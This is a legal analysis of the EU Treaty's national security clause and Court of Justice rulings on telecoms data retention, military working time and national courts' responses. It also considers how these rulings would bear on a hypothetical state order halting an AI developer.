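The ePrivacy Directive covers phone and internet companies. A bank, an airline or an AI developer that receives an order on national security grounds will usually have to rely on other EU rules, so it matters whether the Court was interpreting the national security clause or only Article 1(3) of that directive.

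Vogiatzoglou takes the more general view that the rulings confine the national security clause to "purely governmental" practices, meaning those that involve no private entity subject to EU rules. Advocate General Campos Sánchez-Bordona had written something similar in his Opinion in La Quadrature du Net. He described the activities outside the directive as those that the authorities undertake themselves, without requiring private individuals to cooperate and so without imposing obligations on how they manage their businesses. He was writing about the directive, but nothing in his description is specific to telecoms.

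Another argument is that the national security clause is in a treaty, and a treaty prevails over a directive. If the clause reserved to the states every order they give a company for national security, the ePrivacy Directive could not have governed the British directions, whatever Article 15(1) provided. The Court applied the directive to them, so it must have decided that the clause does not reserve all such orders. It would be odd if that conclusion about the clause held only for phone companies. That conclusion also fits the older cases. Austria's contracts with its passport printer, for example, fell within EU law, and no data directive was involved.

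Some scholars go further. Douwe Korff argues that EU law can apply even when an intelligence service acts alone in using an AI system, because such services constantly share data with bodies that EU law binds, such as the police. Hijmans thinks that the EU's general standards on fundamental rights could in principle apply to the services themselves. Tzanou, who drafted the discussion of Korff, considers his broader reading of EU law possible but debatable. The Court's remarks in paragraph 103 are hard to reconcile with that reading.

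Those who hold the opposite view, that the distinction applies only to one directive, can cite paragraph 101, where the Court said it was necessary to distinguish according to who processes the data "in the context of interpreting Article 1(3)" of the ePrivacy Directive. The Court also accepted that a company's security processing might have fallen outside the 1995 directive. So whether EU law covers a company acting under state orders seems to depend on the wording of the legislation, which the legislature can change.

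The governments in the Council of the EU acted on this assumption when they negotiated a replacement for the ePrivacy Directive. They added an exclusion for national security operations "regardless of who is carrying out those activities", including a private operator acting at an authority's request. The replacement never became law, but the AI Act contains similar wording. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, objected that the GDPR would still apply to the companies concerned. Vogiatzoglou adds that the Court would ultimately decide what counts as a national security activity, and might read such an exclusion as narrowly as it read Article 1(3).

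The tribunal's test of purpose supports the same side. A phone company that copies its records to GCHQ does so only because the state requires it to, and gains nothing from it. Arguably, the company is then working for the state, much as a conscript does. The Court did not mention the Charter when it discussed scope, and Eleni Kosta infers that the Charter does not apply in national security cases, because of Article 4(2). Marcin Rojszczak disagrees, and thinks that the Court's limits on interference with privacy and data protection are unaffected.

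Tzanou's examples show that a private company's involvement is not enough by itself to bring a state's activity under EU data protection law. An intelligence service might analyse its own files with software bought from Palantir, or break into phones with Pegasus, spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group. In both cases a private company makes the tool, but the state uses it and orders nobody to do anything. On a cautious reading of the 2020 rulings, EU data protection law does not cover either practice, although Pegasus is far more intrusive than a list of phone calls.

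The view that confines the distinction to the ePrivacy Directive is probably right on the text of paragraph 101, where the Court compared two directives instead of announcing a rule for all companies. But this helps governments less than they might hope, because a measure outside one directive may still fall within other EU law. After the 2006 ruling, the EU made a new agreement with the United States on passenger data under different treaty powers, and in 2017 the Court tested a planned agreement with Canada against the Charter. These examples show that the 2006 ruling did not put passenger data beyond the reach of EU law. They don't prove that a national order would get the same treatment, because they were acts of the EU itself, which the Charter always binds.

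A halting order does not fit the wording of paragraph 103 in any case. It imposes no obligation to process data, so the ePrivacy Directive would not apply to it. Unlike the van outside the embassy, it is not something the state carries out itself, because it works only if the developer obeys. A developer would have to argue from rules that apply to its own business, starting with the freedom to provide services and the freedom of establishment. The Treaty has no equivalent of the Directive's Article 1(3) excluding security measures from those freedoms.

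## La Quadrature du Net: what national security means and what it can justify

In La Quadrature du Net, the Court of Justice explained what national security is and how much more it can justify than the fight against crime. The Court had already held that EU law applied to laws on storing phone and internet records. It now had to decide what such laws could require, and France and Belgium relied partly on national security. The Court has since repeated both explanations almost word for word.

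### The French and Belgian laws

In *La Quadrature du Net and Others v Premier ministre and Others* (2020), the Court of Justice (CJEU) dealt with three cases together. In C-511/18, the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net and several internet organisations challenged four French decrees from 2015 and 2016. The decrees named the services that could use intelligence techniques, regulated those techniques and set out how people could go to court over them. C-512/18 concerned older French rules that made phone and internet companies keep their customers' traffic and location data, and made other online services keep data identifying anyone who had helped to create content. In C-520/18, a Belgian bar association, two human rights leagues and others challenged a Belgian law of May 2016 that also required operators to keep everyone's data.

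The national courts sent their questions because of Tele2 Sverige and Watson, the 2016 judgment that prohibited states from making operators store everybody's data. According to a CJEU press release (2020), some governments felt this had deprived them of a tool they needed against terrorism and crime. The French court pointed to serious and persistent threats to national security and asked whether the national security clause permitted such storage. The Belgian court noted that Belgium's law also helped protect children from sexual abuse. The Court therefore had to decide whether any of these aims could justify what it had prohibited four years earlier.

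### The definition in paragraph 135

In paragraph 135, the Court said that Article 4(2) leaves states responsible, above all, for protecting "the essential functions of the State and the fundamental interests of society". This includes preventing and punishing any activity "capable of seriously destabilising" a country's "fundamental constitutional, political, economic or social structures", particularly one that directly threatens society, the population or the state itself, such as terrorism.

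The essential functions of the state are those in the sentence before the clause, which include safeguarding national security, so the definition is slightly circular. Even so, it requires a government to point to something the state must be able to do, such as defending its borders or running its courts, and not merely to something it would like to achieve.

The phrase "fundamental interests of society" is less useful for telling national security from public security, because the Court uses nearly the same words for both. In Xella, the case about the Hungarian quarry, Hungary relied only on public security, and it had to show a threat to a fundamental interest of society. A government whose case fits just this part of the definition has probably shown only a public security problem.

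The phrase about destabilising a country's structures is the most demanding part. "Capable of" means that the harm need not have happened yet, but "seriously" and "fundamental" exclude most ordinary trouble. A week-long rail strike costs the economy a lot of money but leaves its structures as they were. Because the Court wrote "or", a threat to one kind of structure is enough. An attack that wiped the records of every bank in the country would qualify even if parliament and the army carried on as usual. Including economic and social structures makes the definition wider than the traditional idea of national security, which is mostly about armies and spies.

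The definition mentions direct threats to the population after the words "in particular", so it most naturally treats them as an especially clear case rather than an extra requirement. This matters for espionage. Catching a spy who copies defence plans is clearly a national security task, but he threatens nobody's life directly, so he fits the definition only through its wider phrase about destabilising the state's structures.

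Terrorism is the Court's example of a national security threat, but *National Security and New Forms of Surveillance* points out that it is also a serious crime, which the EU and the member states fight together. The kind of act therefore doesn't by itself determine whether a case falls under national security.

### The ranking of aims

States may depart from the ePrivacy Directive only for the aims that it lists. In paragraph 136 the Court ranked national security, "read in the light of Article 4(2)", above fighting crime, even serious crime, and above protecting public security. National security can therefore justify more serious interference with fundamental rights.

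The ranking works like a pair of scales. A court first measures how seriously a law interferes with people's rights, and then asks whether the aim is important enough to match. Everybody's traffic and location data weighs a great deal, because it can reveal where people live, whom they see and what their daily habits are. The Court added that storing such data may discourage whistleblowers and people bound by professional secrecy from communicating freely. A list of customers' names and addresses says much less about them. In 2020 the Court arrived at roughly these results:

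| What the state may make companies store | For national security | For serious crime and serious threats to public security | For crime in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's traffic and location data | Yes, during a serious threat | No | No |
| Traffic and location data of selected people or places | Yes | Yes | No |
| Everyone's IP addresses (the numbers that identify internet connections) | Yes | Yes | No |
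| Data the company already holds and would otherwise delete | Yes | Yes | No |
| The identity of every user | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the first row separates national security from serious crime, but that was the row the governments cared about most.

The national security clause gave the aim of the French and Belgian laws more weight when the Court considered whether they were justified, even though it did not take those laws outside EU law. A government that fails to show that its measure falls outside EU law can therefore still rely on the clause to help justify it. The Court was interpreting a privacy directive, but it based the priority of national security on the Treaty, so there is no obvious reason why the same priority should not apply when a state restricts trade or services.

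National security ranks highest among the aims that can justify restricting a right, but the Court said in the same paragraph that a measure must still meet the other requirements of Article 52(1) of the Charter. The restriction must be provided for by law, respect the essence of the right, and be necessary and proportionate. Britain's bulk data scheme in Privacy International served national security but did not meet these requirements.

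### The conditions for an emergency order

Paragraphs 137 to 139 set out when a state may order operators to store everyone's traffic and location data.

- The state must have sufficiently solid grounds for believing that it faces a serious threat to national security.
- The threat must be genuine, and either present or foreseeable.
- The order may last only as long as is strictly necessary. The authorities may renew it if the threat persists, but each order must have a foreseeable duration and storage must not become systematic.
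- Clear and precise rules must protect the stored data against abuse.
- A court, or an independent administrative body whose decisions are binding, must be able to review the order. It must check that the threat exists and that the state has observed the conditions and safeguards.

The Court leaves the states solely responsible for national security, but a judge may still review whether the threat a government describes is real. That threat may be foreseeable rather than present, so the state can act before an attack is under way.

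The Court made another concession in paragraph 137. A law on storing data must normally rest on an objective connection between the data and the law's purpose, and most phone users have no connection with terrorism. The Court accepted that a serious terrorist threat to a country can itself establish the connection, so the state may order operators to keep those users' records too.

For orders to store everyone's data, the Court required effective review but did not say that it must come first. It set a stricter rule for tracking individuals in real time. The authorities may track only people whom they have a valid reason to suspect of involvement in terrorism, and a court or independent body must approve the tracking beforehand. Even under this rule, approval may come shortly afterwards in an urgent case.

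The Court held that a national court that finds such a storage law unlawful may not use national rules to keep it temporarily in effect, even if the state invokes national security. Criminal courts must also disregard evidence obtained through the unlawful storage when the accused cannot comment on it effectively, the judges have no expertise in the field, and the evidence is likely to strongly influence their findings.

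A government should expect to meet some version of the time limit, the need for solid grounds and the right to a court, whatever it orders. The time limit and the need for solid grounds come from proportionality, which applies wherever EU law does, and the right to a court is in Article 47 of the Charter. The rules on protecting stored records do not apply to an order that has nothing to do with data.

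The time limit is probably the weakest condition. An order that the state can renew whenever the threat persists may become permanent through repeated renewals, and the French government had described its threat as persistent from the start. To prevent this, the Court said that storage must not become systematic, but it did not say how many renewals are too many.

### Why murder is not a national security threat

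If only national security allows a state to store everyone's data, governments have a strong reason to describe other matters as national security. The Court dealt with this in G.D. v Commissioner of An Garda Síochána (C-140/20), decided on 5 April 2022. An Garda Síochána is the Irish police. According to eucrim, a legal journal, a convicted murderer contested the use of his traffic and location data as evidence at his trial and challenged the Irish law that had made operators keep it.

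The Irish court that referred the case considered that only general data storage allowed the police to fight serious crime effectively. At the hearing in September 2021, the European Commission argued that particularly serious crime deserved the same treatment as a national security threat, which would have allowed such storage (CJEU 2022, paragraph 60). The argument has some force, because murder victims lose as much as people killed in terrorist attacks, and murder is far more common than terrorism in most of Europe.

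The Court refused. It repeated the definition and explained in paragraph 62 how a threat to national security differs from serious crime. A threat to national security must be genuine and present or at least foreseeable, which means that "sufficiently concrete circumstances" have arisen. Those circumstances allow general storage for a limited period. Crime, even very serious crime, is a general and permanent risk. There will be murders in Ireland every year, so a storage order based on the risk of murder would never have a reason to end, and the emergency measure would become permanent.

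In paragraph 63 the Court added, following its Advocate General, that the Commission's approach would create an intermediate category between national security and public security, and so apply rules made for national security to public security cases. It said in paragraph 64 that operators' lawful storage of data for national security does not affect whether they may store it to fight serious crime.

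Criminals can still threaten national security. Suppose a drug cartel murders judges until no court will hear a case against it. The campaign destabilises the country's constitutional structures, and it has a beginning and perhaps an end. G.D. does not prevent a government from treating it as a national security threat. The Court rejected the idea that an offence qualifies because of its seriousness alone.

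The Court also replied to the complaint that the police would be helpless. It said that a criminal investigation depends on all the available methods, not a single one. States may still, for example, have operators store the data of people already under investigation or with a record of serious offences. Operators can also store data from particular places, such as airports, railway stations and tollbooth areas, or from districts with a high average crime rate, even if the police have no specific sign that somebody is planning a crime there.

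In *GD judgment and privacy rights*, a comment published by the Law Society of Ireland, Kelly (2022) argues that the case law appears to vindicate privacy, but that the Court's suggested alternatives offer no real approach based on the rule of law. Her criticism is fair for one of those alternatives, retaining data from districts with high average crime rates. The Court said that an average crime rate has nothing to do with potentially discriminatory factors, which is hard to accept when high-crime districts are often poor.

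### SpaceNet and the length of storage

Germany had a milder law. SCL's *Court of Justice confirms EU law prevents general and indiscriminate retention* (2022) explains that two internet providers, SpaceNet and Telekom Deutschland, challenged a duty to store most of their customers' traffic and location data from July 2017. Operators had to keep location data for four weeks and the other data for ten. The law aimed to help prosecute serious crimes and prevent specific risks to national security.

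In September 2022 (C-793/19 and C-794/19), the Court acknowledged that the law's retention periods, ten weeks for call records and four weeks for location data, were much shorter than those in the Swedish, British, French, Belgian and Irish laws it had examined before. It still found the law incompatible with EU law, because even that much data can reveal a person's habits and relationships in detail, and because the interference happens when the operator stores the data, before anyone knows what the data will show.

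Governments argued that access to telecoms data helps to prevent attacks like those by Islamist militants in France, Belgium and Britain, Euronews (2022) reported. The Court had already allowed general storage in the face of such a threat. But the German law made operators store data whether or not Germany faced a serious threat, so it did not meet the conditions the Court set in 2020, even though it listed national security among its purposes.

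The Commission again argued in this case that particularly serious crime could count as a national security threat. The CJEU rejected the argument in paragraphs 92 to 94, repeating what it had said in G.D. By the end of 2022 it had given the same definition of national security in three judgments about storage laws and had twice refused to extend it.

### More recent cases

The CJEU's 2024 judgment in *La Quadrature du Net and Others* is a different case from the 2020 judgment of the same name. It concerned French measures against online counterfeiting, which is not a national security matter.

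A Hungarian case from July 2026 shows how the definition can fail in practice. Hungary ordered PQ to leave the country and banned him from returning for ten years, on a proposal from its Constitutional Protection Office (CJEU, 2026). The proposal rested on confidential information that neither PQ nor the authorities dealing with his case had seen. In an earlier case about his settlement permit, the Court had held that procedures of this kind were contrary to EU law. The new dispute was about procedure rather than the meaning of national security, but a definition limits a government only if somebody outside the security service can compare it with the facts.

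The threshold for invoking national security is less settled than its definition. In the Estonian dispute over Huawei equipment, the Advocate General required a risk that is "genuine, present, and sufficiently serious", according to Mondaq's *EU Court to Clarify EU Boundaries on National Security Measures*, and would not accept a general suspicion based on the manufacturer's country of origin. This resembles the test that the Court applied to the Hungarian quarry, but the Advocate General's wording does not include threats that are merely foreseeable, which the Court accepted in 2020. The difference could decide a case in which a government acts before a threat is present.

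### Could an accident count?

The Court of Justice has described national security without settling its limits. *National Security and New Forms of Surveillance* notes that EU law has no agreed definition of the term, and that the European Court of Human Rights has not defined it either, saying only that states may not stretch it beyond its "natural meaning". The boundary with public security is also unclear, because the Court of Justice has said that threats to essential public services, the survival of the population and even military interests can affect public security. The article suggests that timing may separate the two, since a national security threat is present or foreseeable and a public security threat is general and permanent. It reasonably doubts that anyone can always tell a foreseeable danger from a general one.

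An accident is a good test of how broad the definition is, because nobody intends it. Suppose a private company runs a dam above a capital city of 300,000 people, and engineers find a crack that is growing every week. The company means no harm and has followed every rule, but it disputes the engineers' findings and keeps the reservoir full. The government orders it to empty the reservoir and invokes national security.

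Much of the definition's wording fits the dam. Running a dam is an activity, and this one directly threatens the population. A flood that destroyed the capital would also disable the government, the courts and much of the economy, so it could well destabilise the country's fundamental structures. The definition depends on what an activity is capable of doing, not on why somebody carries it out. If the dam stood above a small village, the order would be just as urgent for the villagers, but the claim that the dam could destabilise the country's structures would fail.

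The words "prevention and punishment" suggest a wrongdoer, but states also punish negligence, and they can prevent a disaster without punishing anybody. The Court's wording changed slightly between the judgments. In 2020 it said that the states' responsibility "encompasses" preventing and punishing destabilising activities, which leaves room for other tasks. In G.D. it said that states protect their interests "through" preventing and punishing such activities, which sounds more like a complete description. The Court presented the second version as a restatement of the first, so it probably did not intend to narrow anything. Even on the narrower version, the company's decision to keep the reservoir full is an activity that the state can prevent.

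The reasoning in G.D. helps the government more than one might expect. The possibility that old dams will fail is a general and permanent risk, which could not support a national security claim. But a growing crack in a particular dam is a concrete circumstance, and the danger will end when the company has emptied the reservoir. In this respect the dam resembles a terrorist plot more than an ordinary murder does.

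There are two serious arguments against the government. The first is the ordinary meaning of "national security", because most people would call a cracked dam a matter of public safety, and an intelligence service would have nothing to do with it. The second is that the TFEU deals with natural and man-made disasters separately. Article 196 gives the Union a supporting role in civil protection, and Article 222 lists a "terrorist attack" and a "natural or man-made disaster" as different events, which suggests that a disaster is not a kind of attack under the Treaties. But Article 222 provides for joint action in both situations, and terrorism is still a national security matter, so the article cannot show that disasters fall outside national security.

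An accident can probably fit the definition if it would be grave enough to shake the whole country and the danger is specific. The argument is much weaker than for a deliberate attack, because the Court's only example is terrorism and a judge would be extending the definition to a new kind of threat. A cautious government would therefore plead public security as well. In Campus Oil, the Court accepted that a fuel shortage could threaten public security without asking whether an enemy would cause it. For a dam, public security would almost certainly be enough, since emptying a reservoir is a modest burden compared with losing a city. The distinction would matter if the order were so drastic that only national security could justify it.

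## How French and Estonian courts responded to the data retention rulings

After the Court of Justice ruled in La Quadrature du Net in 2020, the French cases went back to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, which had referred the questions. The French government urged the Conseil d'État not to follow the ruling.

### What the French government asked for

The French rules required operators to store the data for a year, for use by both the police and the intelligence services. Operators that disobeyed, and their staff, risked criminal penalties. Four associations and two telecoms companies, Free and Free Mobile, were challenging the rules.

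The Conseil d'État's *French Data Network et autres* (2021) sets out the Prime Minister's two arguments. The first was that the Court of Justice had plainly ignored the principle of conferral, because Article 4(2) leaves national security to the states, and that its ruling was therefore ultra vires (beyond its powers). The second was that the French Constitution requires the state to protect the nation's fundamental interests, prevent crime and fight terrorism, and that the ruling would stop France from doing so effectively. La Quadrature du Net (2021), one of the claimants, told the judges that this defence was essentially an attempt to deprive the ruling of any effect.

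The first argument had a recent precedent in Germany, where the Federal Constitutional Court ruled in May 2020 that a Court of Justice judgment on the European Central Bank's bond purchases was ultra vires.

On 21 April 2021, the Conseil d'État rejected the first argument in a single paragraph. It said that an administrative judge cannot review whether the Court of Justice has respected the division of powers between the Union and the member states, or deprive the Court's decisions of their binding force on that ground. Verfassungsblog's *The Conseil d'Etat refuses to follow the Pied Piper of Karlsruhe* (2021) welcomed this and called the government's request absurd.

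### The place kept for the Constitution

The second argument was more successful. The Conseil d'État held that the Constitution remains at the top of the French legal order, and derived from this a safeguard that the government can invoke when a claimant relies on EU law to challenge a French rule. The government must show that setting the rule aside would leave a constitutional requirement without effective guarantees. The judge then checks whether EU law gives that requirement equivalent protection. If it does not, and the requirement would in fact go unprotected, the judge rejects the claimant's argument and the French rule stays in force.

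The Conseil d'État found that EU law does not offer protection equivalent to the French Constitution's for security and the fight against crime, because the treaties leave these areas exclusively or mainly to the member states. It quoted the national security clause in reaching this conclusion. The clause had not been enough to show that the Court of Justice had exceeded its powers, but it helped the government pass the first stage of the constitutional test.

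The government still lost on the second stage, because the judges decided that France could follow the Court's conditions without leaving itself unprotected.

### The threat and the orders

The Court of Justice allows general data storage only during a serious threat to national security, so the Conseil d'État asked for evidence of one. It found that six attacks in France in 2020 had killed seven people and wounded eleven, and that the authorities had already foiled two more in 2021. It also cited espionage, foreign interference and the growing activity of extremist groups. It concluded that the threat was serious, real and present, so the state could keep requiring operators to store everyone's data for a year.

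The Conseil d'État found the rules defective, however, because they did not oblige the government to check regularly that the threat still existed. It said such checks must take place at least once a year. As the Court's ruling required, it also struck out crime-fighting as a reason for general storage of traffic and location data. The government had six months to change the rules.

The judges also found fault with the oversight of the intelligence services. An independent commission advised the Prime Minister on requests to see the stored data, but he was free to ignore its advice. According to the Conseil d'État's press release *Connection data* (2021), no Prime Minister had ever ignored the commission's advice against access. The judges still required the advice to be binding, except in urgent cases.

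The government quickly complied with at least part of the ruling. The Conseil d'État, which also advises on draft laws, noted in an opinion on the intelligence bill then before parliament that the government had amended the bill to take account of the decision. The impact study for the amendments arrived on 30 April, nine days after the ruling.

### Old storage under a new heading

Campaigners nevertheless treated the decision as a defeat. EDRi's *France's highest court validates mass surveillance in the long term* accused the Conseil d'État of isolating France in a "security Frexit". A commentary in about:intel argued that the court's "creative interpretation" lets the state retain data indiscriminately and indefinitely.

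They argued that very little had changed for phone users. Operators kept the same data for the same year, and the state now gave national security as the only reason. The police did not lose much either. For investigations into serious crime, the Court of Justice lets the authorities order a company to freeze data it already holds, and the Conseil d'État held that this covered data stored for national security. The Conseil d'État had already rejected the Court of Justice's suggested alternative of storing data only on selected people or places, reasoning that nobody can know in advance who will commit a crime or where.

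The Court of Justice had itself made an exception for national security, and six attacks in one year are good evidence that France fell within it. The Conseil d'État did not simply accept the government's assessment, and it required a yearly check that the courts can review. Banning the data storage outright would have gone further than the Court of Justice did.

This reply is convincing on terrorism but less so on the rest of the decision. The judges considered threats to every interest that French law lets the intelligence services defend, including France's major economic and scientific interests and the prevention of organised crime, and treated all of these as national security. They mentioned foreign attempts to poach experts from French companies, but losing some engineers seems unlikely to seriously destabilise a country's fundamental structures, which is the test in paragraph 135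 of La Quadrature du Net. Police use of the data was also open to challenge. A year later, in G.D., the Irish murder case, the Court of Justice held that the authorities may not use data stored for national security to fight serious crime, which is a less important aim.

The Conseil d'État's decision also gives everyone involved a reason to find each year that a serious threat persists. The court said that EU law left France's constitutional requirements protected for as long as such a threat justified general storage of data. If the threat ended, the police would lose the stored data, and the conflict with the Constitution that the judges had avoided would return.

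If a French government ordered an AI developer to halt, it could expect similar treatment from judges, who would ask for evidence but might interpret national security broadly. It could also invoke the constitutional safeguard, having won the first stage of that argument in 2021.

### Commission v Poland

Poland's Constitutional Court went further than the Conseil d'État. In two judgments in 2021, it declared that the Court of Justice had exceeded its powers when it ordered interim measures concerning Polish courts, and that parts of the EU treaties, as the Court of Justice interpreted them, were contrary to the Polish Constitution. The Commission sued Poland, which eventually accepted all the complaints. The Court of Justice still had to decide whether Poland had broken EU law, and on 18 December 2025 it ruled that Poland had.

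According to the Court of Justice's summary of Commission v Poland (C-448/23), deciding how far the Union's powers extend requires interpreting the treaties, and only the Court can do that definitively. A national court that doubts whether the Union has a certain power must ask the Court for a preliminary ruling. If it believes an earlier ruling went too far, it may ask again, but it may not refuse to apply the ruling.

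Poland relied on the Union's duty to respect national identities in Article 4(2), not on the national security clause in the same article. The difference probably doesn't matter here, because the security clause is also a treaty provision and the Court determines its limits. The French government's ultra vires argument of 2021 would fail for the same reason.

The French safeguard is harder to classify. When the Conseil d'État applies it, the court is protecting the French Constitution and does not claim to interpret EU law. But the Court of Justice said in the Polish case that a state may not use national rules, even constitutional ones, to undermine the unity and effectiveness of EU law. If the Court of Justice found a halting order unlawful and a French court then upheld such an order under the safeguard, France would very likely be in breach of EU law. In 2021 the Conseil d'État avoided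 this conflict by finding that it did not need the safeguard.

Even so, a developer in that position would have lost in Paris, and the Commission would have to decide whether to sue. The Court answered the first Polish judgment, of July 2021, in December 2025, nearly four and a half years later.

### Damages in Estonia

Estonia had the opposite problem from France. Its courts accepted the Court's rulings, and the government and parliament left the law as it was.

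The Estonian rules also made telecoms companies store data on all their customers. In June 2021 Estonia's Supreme Court found the rules incompatible with EU law, but prosecutors kept requesting the data. Those affected included Parvel Pruunsild, a businessman, and Priit Humal, a former deputy mayor of Tartu, whom the state prosecuted for corruption over the sale of a building. Two courts acquitted them. According to *Kes kardab jälgimispopulisti?* (Ginter, 2026), the companies had collected at least 234,200 data points on Pruunsild and 136,670 on Humal in less than a year.

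Both men sued the state, and on 12 November 2026 the Tallinn Administrative Court awarded them 150,000 euros each for the harm to their privacy. ERR News' *Estonian state ordered to pay €300,000 over unlawful collection of communications data* reports the court's finding that Estonian law had conflicted with EU law since the Court of Justice decided Tele2 Sverige and Watson in December 2016. The court held that the authorities had no excuse for not knowing this after the Supreme Court's ruling. They should have stopped asking for the data, told the companies they no longer had to comply, and started to repeal the rules, but more than three years later they had done none of this.

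Estonia pleaded national security and public order. The court agreed that these aims may justify collecting some communications data, but not data about every customer. The plea was weak because Estonia had ordered general storage as a permanent rule, much as Germany had in SpaceNet.

Not everyone whose data the companies stored can expect compensation, because Estonian law requires a claimant against the legislature to belong to a group that suffered particular harm. Pruunsild and Humal met this condition because the state had used the data to prosecute them and the courts had acquitted them. Earlier the same month, the same court dismissed a damages claim by the lawyer Silver Reinsaar over the storage of his own data, according to ERR's *Kohus ei andnud sideandmete kogumise asjas advokaadile õigust* (2026). Ginter credits Reinsaar with winning the 2021 case in the Court of Justice that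 preceded the Supreme Court's ruling.

The award is not final. The state has until 14 December to appeal to the Tallinn Circuit Court, and there seem to be no reports of an appeal. Ginter, a legal scholar who has criticised the storage rules since 2017, wrote after 27 November that the judgment had not yet taken effect.

### What delay means for a halting order

Nearly ten years passed between the Court's 2016 ruling and the award in Tallinn, and Ginter writes that Estonia still has not brought its law into line. The Tallinn court postponed its judgment at least ten times and gave the length of the file, more than 5,000 pages, as one of its reasons, according to ERR's *Kohus lükkas Pruunsilla ja Humala otsuse kuulutamise kümnendat korda edasi*.

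A state can therefore break EU law for a long time if it is willing to pay later, and 300,000 euros is not much for a government. Phone companies can stay in business while they store data, but an AI developer whose training run has stopped loses time against its competitors from the first day, and cannot recover that time through a judgment several years later.

The developer's best chance of a timely remedy would be an emergency application to a national judge. The Conseil d'État mentioned two French emergency procedures in 2021, one of which lets a judge suspend a rule until the court decides whether it is legal. But a judge with only a few days and an incomplete file will hesitate to restart a model that the government describes as a danger to the country, so a 90-day order might well run its full course.

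If the developer claimed damages, it would find one part of the claim easier than most phone users do, since an order addressed to a single company clearly harms that company in particular. It could also put a figure on much of its loss, such as idle computers and cancelled contracts. Proving a serious breach would be harder. Estonia had ignored clear rulings, including one from its own Supreme Court, while the first government to halt an AI developer would be acting before any court had ruled on such an order. Even if the order was unlawful, a judge could find the mistake excusable and award nothing. The Estonian dispute over Huawei equipment raises the separate question of whether a state owes compensation for a lawful security order. The state would be much more likely to owe damages for a second order issued after the Court of Justice had condemned the first.

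Companies that carry out an unlawful order may face claims too. Pruunsild is also suing the telecoms company Telia for one million euros, according to ERR's *Pruunsild ja Humal nõuavad kohtus riigilt kahjuhüvitist*, although Estonian law required Telia to keep the data. A data-centre operator that cut off an AI developer on a minister's instructions could face a similar claim.

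## Soldiers, security clearances and a parliamentary inquiry: what the clause still leaves to the states

France and Estonia had to defend their storage rules under EU law because those rules imposed obligations on phone companies. Much of what a state does for its own security places no obligations on companies, and governments have kept more freedom in those areas. Three judgments after the 2020 rulings, on a soldier's overtime, a witness's name and a company's security clearance, show roughly where EU law stops applying.

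### A week on guard in Slovenia

B. K. was a non-commissioned officer in the Slovenian army. From February 2014 to July 2015 he spent seven days a month on guard duty at his barracks, sometimes keeping watch and sometimes waiting in case his superiors needed him. The defence ministry paid him his normal salary for eight hours of each of those days and an allowance of 20% of basic pay for the remaining hours. He sued for overtime pay and lost twice. Slovenia's Supreme Court then asked the Court of Justice whether the Working Time Directive, which limits the average working week to 48 hours and guarantees rest periods, covers soldiers who stand guard in peacetime.

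In *B. K. contre Republika Slovenija (Ministrstvo za obrambo)* (2021), France and Spain argued that soldiers' working hours are part of how a state organises its armed forces, which Article 4(2) places outside EU law altogether. The Court accepted that an army's main tasks, defending the territory and safeguarding national security, are essential functions that the Union must respect. But in paragraph 40 it repeated the mere-fact rule and extended it to measures that protect a state's territory.

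The best precedent for the governments was Dory (2003), in which a German man complained that only men had to do military service and the Court held that EU law did not govern Germany's choice of conscription. In B.K. the Court explained that the EU has no rules on conscription, whereas it has harmonised working time (paragraph 42). In Kreil (2000), by contrast, the Court applied the EU's directive on equal treatment at work to Germany's ban on women in all military posts outside the medical and music services. The test is therefore whether an EU rule deals with the particular matter, even if the matter is military.

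### Reading the rules so that the army can do its job

Article 4(2) still helped the governments at the next stage. In paragraph 43 the Court held that working time rules, when they apply to soldiers, must not hinder the state's essential functions. Courts must therefore take account of the state's international responsibilities, the threats it faces and its geopolitical situation when they interpret the rules. A country with a hostile neighbour can presumably exempt more of its soldiers' work than a country without one. The Court based this duty on the sentence about essential functions, which comes just before the national security clause.

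However, the directive covers all sectors, public and private, except where the particular features of certain activities, such as those of the armed forces or the police, inevitably conflict with it. The Court reads this exclusion strictly, limiting it to what is necessary to protect the interests behind it, and looks at what a worker does rather than which service employs him (paragraphs 55 and 56). It had taken the same approach to Hungarian police in 2020. According to Agence Europe's *Working Time Directive applies to Hungarian police officers guarding external borders*, even patrols on the outer border of the Schengen area did not, at first sight, qualify for the exclusion.

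The Court also pointed to two other directives, on protective equipment and on electromagnetic fields, which make exceptions for soldiers. Those exceptions would have been unnecessary if the general exclusion already covered every soldier (paragraph 67).

Between them, the two principles produced a list of military work to which the directive does not apply:

- Initial training, including compulsory military service, and operational training.
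- Military operations, at home or abroad. While an operation lasts, the exemption can extend to other work on which it depends, if a rota would harm the operation.
- Work so specialised or sensitive that the army cannot rotate the people who do it.
- Work during exceptional events, such as disasters or attacks, if keeping to the rules would endanger the public.

The first two exemptions also apply in peacetime. But the directive in principle covers soldiers who do administrative work, maintenance, repairs, health care or policing, because it covers civilians who do the same work in similar conditions.

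Paragraph 84 goes beyond working time. Each state alone decides which military operations to carry out and how hard to train its soldiers for them, and the Court said it cannot review those choices because they fall outside EU law. A soldier ordered on a three-week exercise cannot use EU law to argue that two weeks would have been enough. None of the judgments on phone data gave the states anything this clear.

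The exemptions on the list are narrower than paragraph 84, because they only take work outside one directive. A recruit in training cannot rely on the Working Time Directive, but after Kreil she can presumably still rely on EU law against sex discrimination. A later case, C-522/24, is consistent with this. The Court found that the Italian defence ministry had lawfully suspended an officer without pay for refusing a Covid vaccine. According to Defence Matters, the ruling allows special duties for soldiers as long as the difference in treatment is not based on a ground that EU discrimination law protects.

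B. K. himself gained little. The Court left the Slovenian judges to decide whether his guard duty was a military operation, and Slovenia's service rules describe guard duty as a peacetime combat task. Even if the directive applied, his waiting hours would count as working time, but the directive would not set what the army had to pay for them.

### French objections

French politicians had objected before the Court ruled. The MP Gérard Menuel complained in *Remise en cause du statut de militaire* that the Advocate General treated soldiers like any other workers and so threatened the head of state's freedom to use the armed forces, a principle of the French Constitution. CREOGN, the research centre of the French gendarmerie, wrote that the judgment dismissed the President's position.

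Afterwards, in a text that the Assemblée nationale published, the government argued that the Court's distinction between high-intensity work and ordinary service does not suit a fully professional army. It said a directive that applied on and off was incompatible with how France organises its forces. Revue Politique et Parlementaire's *Le Conseil d'État juge applicable aux militaires la directive européenne* argued more broadly that Article 4(2) itself keeps soldiers outside the directive.

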